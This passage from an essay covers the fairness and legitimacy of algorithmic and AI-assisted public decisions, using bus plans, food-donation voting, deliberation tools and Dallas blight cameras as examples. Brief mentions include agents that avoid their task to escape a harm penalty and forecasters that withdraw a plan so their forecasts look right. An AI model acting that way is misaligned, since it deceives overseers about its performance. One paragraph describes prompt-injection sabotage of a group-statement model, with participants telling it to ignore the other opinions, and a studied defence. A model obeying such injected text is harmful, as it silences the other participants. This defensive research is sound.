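As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving it further when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose that earlier plans as drastic as A cost minorities 5 points on average, and that this record is as reliable as the new forecast. The adjusted loss is 3 points, halfway between the forecast of 1 and the past average of 5, so A fails the limit. The adjustment reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and A still wins on the weighted score because its average change is now 1.0 and C's is 0.8.

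The illusory gains can be large. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. They used a common method in which a predictive model both chooses the assignments and estimates how much they help. The estimated gain was about 60%. Studies of real refugee data that used the same kind of evaluation had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

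Bastani and colleagues show that false gains can appear despite the usual precautions, even when the model is accurate on test data and researchers choose a policy with one dataset and evaluate it with another. One reason is that when a model has little data about some cases, its predictions for them are pulled towards the average, and the optimiser exploits the resulting errors. In the bus example, if few of the minority answered a survey, a model might pull the minority's predicted loss towards the majority's gain. Boston's analysts did something similar when they added three imaginary average parents to every school.

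A randomised trial gives a more reliable estimate. If a trial sent refugees to cities at random, researchers can count how many found work among those who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. One team studying refugee placement has since produced estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these rigorously establish gains. A city can't randomly assign a whole bus network to individual residents, but it could try plan A in a few neighbourhoods before relying on a forecast that nobody will object to the plan.

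### Combining conflicting preferences

The average in the bus example treats welfare as a number that the city can add up across people. If the city knows only how each person ranks the plans, it faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options, and a finite group of two or more people who may rank them in any order. The group wants a rule that turns every possible combination of rankings into one consistent ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

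- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three districts of equal size rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two districts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan is chosen, two districts prefer another.

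Not every vote ends this way, and the theorem doesn't rule out good group decisions. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if, for example, people disagree only about how much to spend and each prefers options closer to their own favourite amount. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings, which don't show how much each person gains or loses. The residents' rankings show that 80% put plan A first, but not that the minority would lose 6 points.

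Adding up welfare avoids Arrow's result only if a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the city's analysts worry that some people exaggerate, so they rescale each group's changes to make the largest one count as 1. The majority's changes become 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the minority's become −1, −0.17 and 0. Plan A now has the highest average, 0.6, compared with 0.37 for B and 0.4 for C. It also saves the most, so it wins at every weight. The residents' feelings haven't changed, only the analysts' assumption about how to compare them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue and will conflict with some people's values.

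### Norms that nobody can list

A city that has settled its weights still can't list everything they should apply to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this problem to writing a contract. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one, because they can't foresee every situation, because drafting costs too much, or because a court couldn't verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same limits, so gaps in an objective function are routine and largely unavoidable.

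They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its objective function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around the vase. She knows the contract includes implied terms from law and custom, and that she may have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

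Adding a rule about vases wouldn't help for long. The boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, which matter more than the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that giving a machine a full list of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that the machine will have to consult outside sources of norms in new situations, as the worker does.

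Language models have since become one such source. A planning program could query a model about whether people would resent losing a bus that serves a cemetery more than one that serves a car park, even if nobody had listed either case. This fills some of the gaps in the program's information, but the answer affects the decision only if a designer gives it some weight.

Economists also point out that if a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which tests measure badly, so a fixed salary can work better. The city can likewise measure savings far more accurately than welfare, so it might count savings only up to a target of $8 million. A and B would then tie on savings, and B would beat A at any positive weight on welfare because its average change is higher. The cap protects the minority from an excessive drive to save money, but not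 from a forecast that underestimates their loss.

### When people respond to the forecast or the rule

Forecasts can change what they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that shows drivers the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest.

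Suppose 10% of residents would object to the bus plan if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point, because people complain more readily when they expect others to complain too. If the city forecasts 10%, then 15% object, and if it forecasts 15%, then 17.5% object. Only a forecast of 20% is accurate, because 20% then object. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that an accurate forecast always exists if the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes. The city could find it by using the share who objected to one plan as its forecast for the next similar plan. In this example, each update halves the gap to 20%, but the method is only sure to work if people don't respond too strongly to the forecast.

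A decision rule can create the kind of jump that makes an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose the city promises to withdraw any plan if it forecasts that more than 15% of residents will object, and more than 15% would object to its current plan if it went ahead. A forecast of 15% or less is then too low, and a higher forecast is too high because the city withdraws the plan, leaving residents nothing to object to.

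Forecasters can still be right on average. If the city forecast 15% for six such plans and slightly more for a seventh, it would withdraw the seventh. Then 17.5% of residents would object to each of the six and nobody to the seventh, an average of 15%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always achieve this kind of accuracy efficiently, but adds that the resulting forecasts are not always desirable. Here, the city would have withdrawn a plan just to make its forecasts look right. Even the accurate forecast of 20% does harm, because publishing it doubles the number of objectors.

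Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by learning how people behave and predicting well by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts of opposition creates an incentive for both.

People may also deliberately change their behaviour to get a better decision. The Colombian government used a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that scores suddenly bunched at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the scoring formula. The manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

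Groups could manipulate the bus decision in a similar way. If no group may lose more than 1 point, the minority can report that they would lose 2 points under plan B. This rules out B and leaves C, under which they lose nothing. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but then people could not check how the city decided.

Designers can instead anticipate the manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers measured how hard people found it to change each habit, then built a model that took this difficulty into account. Outgoing texts, for instance, were easier to change than incoming calls. When participants learned the rule, a standard model's predictions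 became 23% worse on average, compared with about 8% for the new model.

A city could apply the idea by giving a form email less weight than attendance at a public meeting, because the email is easier to produce in bulk. But a parent who works nights may care as much as a retired neighbour and still be unable to attend, so this defence against exaggeration could bias the forecast towards people with free time.

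### Agents that take bystanders into account

Some researchers have built consideration for others into an agent's training. The agents of Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, learn by reinforcement learning in simple simulated worlds. Each agent receives its own reward, plus a bonus when it finishes:

bonus = c × expected future reward of the others, given the state in which the agent leaves the world

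The "caring coefficient" *c* plays the same role as *w* in the bus example. The agent uses a set of possibilities for who the others are and what they want, with a probability for each, so it doesn't need to know either exactly.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. Each lost a point for every step, and the second agent lost many more if it never got the key. Here both agents acted at the same time, so the first received a share of the second's reward throughout instead of a bonus at the end.

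| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An indifferent agent left with the key. Returning it lowered the agent's score by 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 on the other agent's points was enough to make the first agent return it. This small coefficient produced nearly all the benefit to the pair. With a coefficient above 1, the agent also let the other go first, which lost it 8 points and gained the other 8.

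Caring about one person can make another worse off. In a second experiment, the shortest path to an exit crossed Alice's garden, and she lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. The agent went around the garden when its coefficient for Alice was 1. When the coefficient was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent, Bob, to take the longer path too. At that coefficient, preventing one more person from crossing the garden was worth 200 points to the agent, more than the combined points lost to the fence and Bob's extra steps.

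Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that penalises harm but gives no credit for helping. Applied to the buses, it would count the minority's losses but not the majority's gains, so Plan A would win only when *w* is below 2, instead of 10.

The experiments assume that the agent already has reasonable estimates of what others want, and that the others don't adapt to it. The researchers did not try to obtain such estimates for real people. They acknowledge that an agent may avoid finishing its task to escape the penalty for harm, and that someone could set the coefficients so that the agent hurts people instead of helping them.

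Later research has refined the method. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, imagine a robot cook in a student kitchen that cleans up, leaves some milk for others and protects students with allergies. They suggest giving each group its own coefficient, larger for groups that are worse off, and combining the values of people within a group by voting, which brings back the problem of conflicting rankings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures harm against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't blamed for changes it didn't cause. For example, a bus plan shouldn't count as harmful just because fuel prices rose in the same month.

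Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to bystanders when an assistant cares only about its user. They generated 400 small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, and measured how much a bystander's actions affected what happened next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, trained assistants reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The figure was highest for assistants that could freeze the bystander and aimed to work out the user's goal and help reach it. It was lowest for assistants that had the same ability but aimed to keep the user's options open.

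The researchers then gave the user's and the bystander's control equal weight. An assistant had previously reduced the bystander's control in 106 worlds. The new objective increased it in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but users earned significantly less. Yang and colleagues write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", so their method doesn't settle the choice of weights either.

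### The priorities language models apply by default

A language model that recommends a decision applies some priorities even when nobody chooses the weights. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The models received the total budget and a short description of each country's problems, and split the money among 72 items in 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, producing 48 budgets.

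The table compares the models' average with approximate shares of European social spending. The last column shows what each area would get if a model gave every item on the list the same amount.

| Area | Models' average | Actual share | Equal amount per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% | 10% |

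Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect actual budgets less than public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent. Part of the gap arises because the models also had to fund areas such as education and justice, which the actual shares leave out, so every other area had to get a smaller share. But that can't explain why the models gave less to pensions than to health, when governments spend about 50% more on pensions.

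The layout of the list may explain more. Pensions had only five items and housing had seven, and the models' shares for housing and employment are close to what an equal split across items would give. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, just above the 7% they would get from an equal split. The prompt also mentioned housing shortages in both countries. Repeating the test with the same areas but a different number of items in each would show how much of the result reflects the models' priorities.

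The models' budgets also differed from one another. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% to pensions, more than three times GPT-4o's share, so a government's budget would depend heavily on which model it used. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests. These are older models, and newer ones may produce different results.

A budget that differs from current spending isn't necessarily wrong, but none of these proposals allows for what pensioners would lose. The prompt didn't include each country's current pension spending. A government that cut pensions to 15% of social spending would probably provoke far more anger than Boston's timetable did.

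Giving the model a principle to follow can also change its priorities in unexpected ways. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests how language models divide money among people asking for aid. When the prompt mentioned only "funding priority", the typical model gave $165 more to people whose hardship had outside causes than to people who had caused their own. The gap grew to $381 when the prompt named merit as the criterion, and to $280 when it named need. The increase under need is surprising because a person who is to blame for losing their home needs shelter as much as anyone else.

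## How people judge the process and the decision-maker

Suppose two cities each close a bus route because too few people use it. In one, riders learn about the closure from a notice at the stop. In the other, the transport office publishes passenger counts for every route and holds a meeting, where a driver points out that a ticket machine was broken all March. The office thanks him and corrects the count, which is still too low to save the route. Both groups of riders lose their bus, but those in the second city will probably resent it less and be more willing to accept the office's next decision.

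Procedural fairness is how fair people find the way a decision was made, apart from its outcome. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler brought together the research on it in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). The second city's riders had voice because they could state their case before the office decided. The office was neutral because it applied the same test to every route, and it treated the driver with respect. It also gave people a chance to correct errors, a requirement in the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's 1980 rules for fair procedures. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler counts voice and neutrality as fairness of decision-making, and respect and trust as fairness of personal treatment.

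### Why people value a hearing

Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer to people even when it cannot change the result. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They had 179 students draw up class timetables, with a target for how many to complete. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others gave it only after the experimenter had announced the target, when it could no longer change anything, and a third group had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

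So people value voice partly because it might influence the decision and partly because it lets them be heard. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) likewise describes both mechanisms as established and adds that people's wish to speak depends on the authority they would be complaining to.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that the fairness of the procedure strongly affected their satisfaction and their view of the authorities. Interviews alone can't rule out that people call a procedure fair because they won. The student experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got a say.

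A fair procedure doesn't make people like a bad result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, explain that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their judgement of the institution depends more on the procedure. They also find that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. Riders who lose route 14 will be unhappy either way, but a fair process could keep them from demanding a new transport office. Boston's dispute over school times escalated in a similar way, into a dispute over who should run the schools.

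*How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* finds that the public's acceptance of courts depends more on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people than on neutrality or the chance to be heard. This is awkward for designers of automated decisions because people may not believe that software is concerned about them, even if it applies one rule to everybody and accepts comments at any hour.

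### When the decision-maker is a machine

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. Participants read about decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and preferred a human to make them, even when the machine's decision turned out well. The preference was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Participants objected less when the machine only advised a human, or when the researchers described it as more expert or more capable of feeling, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Most participants had probably never talked with a capable AI system, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

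Research on forecasts is more mixed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had participants estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. Participants moved their estimates 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

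These results conflict less than they seem to. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and they were estimating a person's weight, a question with a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Min Kyung Lee compared types of task directly in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018). People found algorithms about as fair as human managers at assigning work and scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, which they thought required human judgement.

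The largest review so far, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Xin Qin and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It combined 163 studies with more than 82,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. If either condition was missing, they preferred a human. A resident could therefore accept software that plans the city's bus routes but resent the same software for refusing her request for a taxi for disabled passengers. On this account, higher stakes don't necessarily make people averse to AI, since they may want the most capable system for an important decision. Higher stakes do so when they make people want someone to consider their own case.

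How people react to an algorithm's decision also depends on whether it favors them. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that successful applicants were less pleased when an algorithm had accepted them than when a person had, apparently because they found it harder to credit the acceptance to their own merit. Among rejected applicants, it made little difference who had decided. A company that surveyed only the people it rejected might therefore miss the drawback of using an algorithm.

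People can also prefer one kind of decision-maker in advance and then judge its decisions less favourably. In Chugunova and Luhan's study, most participants preferred an algorithm to a human for dividing money, but participants rated the decisions more favourably when a human made them. They tolerated a division that differed from their own ideal if it fitted some recognisable idea of fairness, but reacted strongly against one that fitted none. This matters when training a policy as a neural network, because even a good division may look arbitrary to people if it follows no principle they recognise.

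People can be less angry at a machine than at a person for the same wrong. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Gray and colleagues found that sexist hiring outraged people less when an algorithm did it, because they were less likely to attribute it to prejudice. People can thus be reluctant both to let machines decide and to blame them. An employer could therefore reduce anger at a biased decision by having software make it.

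Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more likely to choose an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts. It hardly mattered how much they could adjust them, and a limit of two points on a hundred-point scale was enough. However, the participants were using the forecasts themselves. Residents affected by a decision can rarely change it, so researchers have tried other ways of involving them.

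### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects unsold food and has volunteers deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The people involved have different priorities for deciding which organisation gets each donation. A volunteer may prefer a short drive, while a pantry in a poor district may care more about need. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build the allocation rule.

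Each participant trained a model of their own judgement. They compared dozens of pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and time since their last donation. A machine-learning program inferred from these comparisons how much weight the participant gave each feature. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. They then compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better.

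When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three organisations, a model gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose five models vote:

| Ranking | Models | Points for pantry | Points for shelter | Points for school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry, shelter, school | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
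| Shelter, school, pantry | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Three of the five models prefer the pantry to the shelter, but the shelter wins because no model ranks it last. If the school weren't eligible that day, the pantry would win by three points to two. The ranking of pantry and shelter therefore depends on a third option, which breaks one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The participants also agreed to weight the groups' models unequally, giving the most weight to the staff's and the least to the donors'.

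Lee and colleagues tested the rule on past donations. Compared with the staff's decisions, it would have sent more food to poorer places with worse access to food, without making the drives much longer. Participants also said that building a model made them think harder about their views, and many came to see the allocation as fairer. But the participants were a few dozen people who already cared about the organisation, and the researchers worked with them for many months. The method also assumes that the list of features is complete. A model trained on travel time and poverty can't represent a volunteer's belief that a particular shelter wastes food. In the researchers' tool, a staff member still chose among the recommended organisations and could take such concerns into account.

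### Statements written for a group

Voting by model works when a decision repeats every day and its options have the same features. A one-off question, such as whether to lower the voting age, calls for people to exchange reasons. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and presented it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Several of them had also worked on Democratic AI.

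About five people each write their opinion privately. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting method combines the predicted rankings to pick the statements the group sees. The members then write criticisms, the system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the group votes on the result.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one, a member of each group wrote a rival statement and earned a bonus if the others liked it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. After deliberating, group members were about 8 percentage points more likely to be on the same side of a question. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. The result also held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the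 British population.

As in the Democratic AI experiments, the human competitors were amateurs, so a professional mediator might have done better than the machine. The system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on a false belief. Participants never spoke to one another, which saves time but removes the personal side of fair treatment that seemed to matter most in the research on courts.

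People may also be reluctant to join a discussion run by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described a public discussion to 1,850 Germans and varied whether humans or AI would run it. People who read about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. The effect was weaker among those who thought that AI benefits society. If reluctant people stay away, an AI-run assembly will overrepresent people who like AI and could report agreement that the wider population doesn't share.

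Organisers could avoid this reaction by not disclosing that they used the software, but that would put the legitimacy of the result at risk. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) argues that policymakers should disclose more as a model's role grows from correcting grammar to contributing substance. It also argues that disclosure supports legitimacy only if people already control the tool, check its output and answer for the result.

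### Several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide a disagreement by describing it in words that everyone can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, instead produces a short list of statements, each of which represents part of the population. If *n* people are to get *k* statements, every group of *n/k* people who share a view should get one that represents it. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 people. In the city with three bus plans, the fifth of residents who depend on the expensive routes would be just enough people to get their own statement if there were five statements.

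The method uses a language model to write statements that a given set of people would support and to predict how strongly each person would agree with a statement. The program looks for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, assigns it to them, sets them aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model does both tasks perfectly, no group of 20 people would all rate some other statement above a certain level and their assigned statements below it.

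They tried the method on a question about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 Americans, 93 felt that the five resulting statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". In a later paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia prove weaker guarantees for a model that makes mistakes, and apply the method to residents' proposals for improving a city.

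The method depends heavily on its predictions, and simulated people tend to vary less than real ones. A model that underestimates how much two residents differ could assign them both to a statement that neither quite believes. The method also leaves the decision to officials, who would learn that a fifth of residents can't manage without their bus but would still have to decide how much weight to give that.

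### Agents that answer for citizens

Most people don't have time to write opinions on every public question. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), examines whether a personal AI agent could take part on their behalf. César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy in 2018 as a middle way between electing representatives and voting on everything directly. It resembles WeBuildAI but covers all of politics instead of food donations.

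The thesis uses an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw policies in random pairs, drawn from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs, far more than anyone would answer. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors trained six language models on some of the answers and tested them on the rest.

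The models predicted people's choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. However, the bundle rule is easy to beat. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data, picking the more popular proposal predicted choices better than the language models did, so a fair test of an agent would include that rule. The six models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are also several generations old.

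People might not accept such agents even if the agents were accurate. A citizen whose agent guesses her view correctly has influence, but nobody has listened to her. The experiment on timetables suggests that she would miss being listened to, because students valued speaking even when it couldn't affect the target.

Another part of the thesis uses data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to study sabotage. A system that writes a group statement has to read every submission, so a participant could submit an instruction to the model, such as a request to ignore the other opinions. The success of these attacks, known as prompt injections, varies with the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero investigates a defence that screens for injected instructions, converts opinions into a structured form and trains the model to resist, and concludes that reasoning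 makes models more robust. The structured form has a drawback if it removes the details that made a participant feel heard.

### Blight scores in Dallas

In most places, a person still makes the final decision, but software selects the cases that person reviews. Dallas began testing such a system in April 2026, with 100 cameras on 50 trucks that collect brush and bulky waste. The cameras photograph homes from the street, and software from the company City Detect checks the images for tall grass, litter, graffiti and structural damage. The software then gives flagged properties a "blight score" from 1 to 4, with 4 the most severe, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026).

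By early September the software had flagged more than 21,000 properties, and staff had reviewed detections and sent about 1,800 "courtesy notices". Later that month, *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026) reported about 3,700 notices and the first 57 citations, at 34 properties. The city had aimed for about 5,200 notices a year.

Before the council approved the contract, two department directors assured it that staff would stay in charge. In their slides, *Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology*, Christian and Gillespie (2025) promised "a human in the loop for all actions" and ruled out automated ticketing. The city appears to have kept that promise, but residents object to several things that a human reviewer can't fix.

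Human review works best against obvious mistakes. One homeowner thought a score of 2 for the paint on a chimney was too severe. An employee who looks at the photograph can ignore the score or drop the case. By early September, staff had sent notices to fewer than a tenth of the flagged properties. They may have dropped many of the others, but the published figures don't separate rejected detections from those staff hadn't yet examined.

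Residents also ask who decided what counts as blight. The employee who reviews the pictures applies that definition but cannot change it. Others object to having their homes photographed at all, and review cannot address that objection because it happens after the picture is taken. The city responds to them by limiting the system. The software blurs faces and number plates, and City of Dallas' *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025) states that the police have no direct access to the data.

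The most serious complaint is that the system penalises poorer residents more than others. Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels* reports that the flagged violations are concentrated in the city's poorer south, and that councilmember Chad West warned of "a tax on the poor". Corning (2026), in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*, cites a local television station's finding that the citations fall disproportionately on homeowners who may be unable to afford repairs. According to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*, residents told reporters that stricter enforcement also threatens the Bottom, a historic neighbourhood that began as a Freedmen's Town. City officials deny any such intention.

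Even a perfectly accurate reviewer would reproduce this pattern if peeling paint is more common in poorer neighbourhoods. In one respect the cameras are more neutral than the older system, which relied largely on complaints, because they photograph every street whether or not anyone there has a grudge against a neighbour. But the same rule is much harder on a family that can't pay for a roof than on one that can. Nobody has published a test of whether the software scores homes in southern neighbourhoods more harshly than similar homes elsewhere. The city could test this by having inspectors visit a random sample of homes across Dallas without knowing the scores.

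The software also influences reviewers' choices, because its scores help determine which properties they see first (Popular AI, 2026, *Dallas AI blight score*). Suppose two houses have the same broken window, and the software scores one 4 and the other 2. A reviewer who works down from the highest scores sends a notice to the first owner and may never get to the second. The owners are then treated unequally, even though each decision the reviewer made was sound.

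The notices make matters worse because they can give homeowners a reason to distrust the city, whatever they think of cameras. The city manager wrote that a courtesy notice "is not a warning or a violation", but Grace L. quotes a letter that announced "violations identified" and warned of a possible citation if they remained.

Owners can question a notice and contest a citation, but Popular AI found it unclear whether they have a right to see the photograph, the score or the reasons for it. According to City of Dallas' *Civil Citations About and Paying*, people can take a citation to a hearing officer without an appointment on Mondays and Friday mornings. Places are limited, and anyone who misses out has to wait for the afternoon session or return another day, which is easier for a retired owner than for someone paid by the hour. Fourie and colleagues' rule that a named person should answer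 for each decision was written for language models, but it would help here too. If a notice included the photograph, the rule and the name of the employee who approved it, the owner would know what to dispute and whom to contact.

### Voice without influence

Students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had fixed the target rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say did, although their opinions could not change it. If that holds generally, cynical city officials could reduce resistance to a decision they have already made by consulting residents afterwards. MacCoun (2005) calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword in the subtitle of his review of the research. An AI system makes the tactic easier, because it can thank 20,000 residents individually for comments that no official will read.

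Other experiments suggest that the tactic can backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues reported in 1979 that people who had voiced an opinion and still got an unfair result could be more dissatisfied than people who had never spoken, particularly when they learned that others shared their view. Folger called this the frustration effect. The students working on timetables had little at stake and no reason to compare opinions. Residents who face a loss do have a reason, and they can see from a petition with thousands of signatures that many others said the same thing and got nowhere. Boston's district surveyed thousands of parents, gave the answers little weight, and still faced a revolt.

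Empty voice therefore seems to work when people care little or can't find out that it was empty. Even then it misleads them, so letting people check what their contribution changed is better protection.

With WeBuildAI, anyone who has the models can check whether a participant's model changed the result by removing it and counting again. In the donation vote, removing one of the two models that ranked the shelter first would make the pantry win by six points to five, so that participant's model changed where the food went. With the Habermas Machine, participants can compare drafts to see whether a criticism changed the statement, but not whether the statement changed a policy. A council could commit in advance to vote on the statement, or to answer each of several statements in writing.

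Dallas has scheduled a council hearing on its cameras for December 2026, a year after the council approved them. West had proposed cutting their funding but set the proposal aside in exchange for the hearing. Residents will therefore speak after the decision, much like the students who spoke too late, but the city can still withdraw from the contract without penalty on ten days' notice.

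## When avoiding anger is the wrong aim

In February 1958, the school board of Little Rock, Arkansas, asked a federal court to let it postpone desegregation for two and a half years because so many residents were angry about it. The board wanted to send the nine Black students at Central High School back to segregated schools. The previous September, the governor had used the National Guard to keep the students out of Central, and crowds had threatened them until President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them.

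A system that minimised predicted anger would also have recommended the delay, and its forecast of anger would have been right. The Supreme Court refused the delay in *Cooper v. Aaron*, holding that the students' constitutional rights were "not to be sacrificed or yielded to the violence and disorder". The governor then closed the city's high schools for a year, and voters backed him by more than two to one.

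### Anger in defence of an injustice

This anger came from the loss of an advantage, one of the three sources, and the people losing it were the majority. As with the bus plans, giving a minority extra weight doesn't protect it if enough people are on the other side. If a program counts 1 point against desegregation for each angry resident and 500 points in favour for each of the nine students, 4,501 angry residents are enough to keep the school segregated.

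Defenders of such systems can reply that avoiding anger doesn't have to be the whole objective. A designer could make equal treatment a constraint that no number of protesters can outweigh. Another remedy, which the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977, is to leave out preferences that come from malice, envy or sadism when adding up what people want. Forecasting anger would still be useful, since a city that expects a mob can arrange an escort.

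That deals with the arithmetic, but both remedies need someone to recognise the injustice first. A forecast of anger can't identify it, because a parent who wants to keep Black children out of a school may be as furious as one who has lost her childcare. A designer in Arkansas in 1950 might well have entered segregation as the constraint, since state law required it. Even well-meaning people can find an injustice hard to recognise. Boston's officials presented their unequal school start times as a gain for racial equity, but the NAACP opposed the schedule.

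### People who no longer complain

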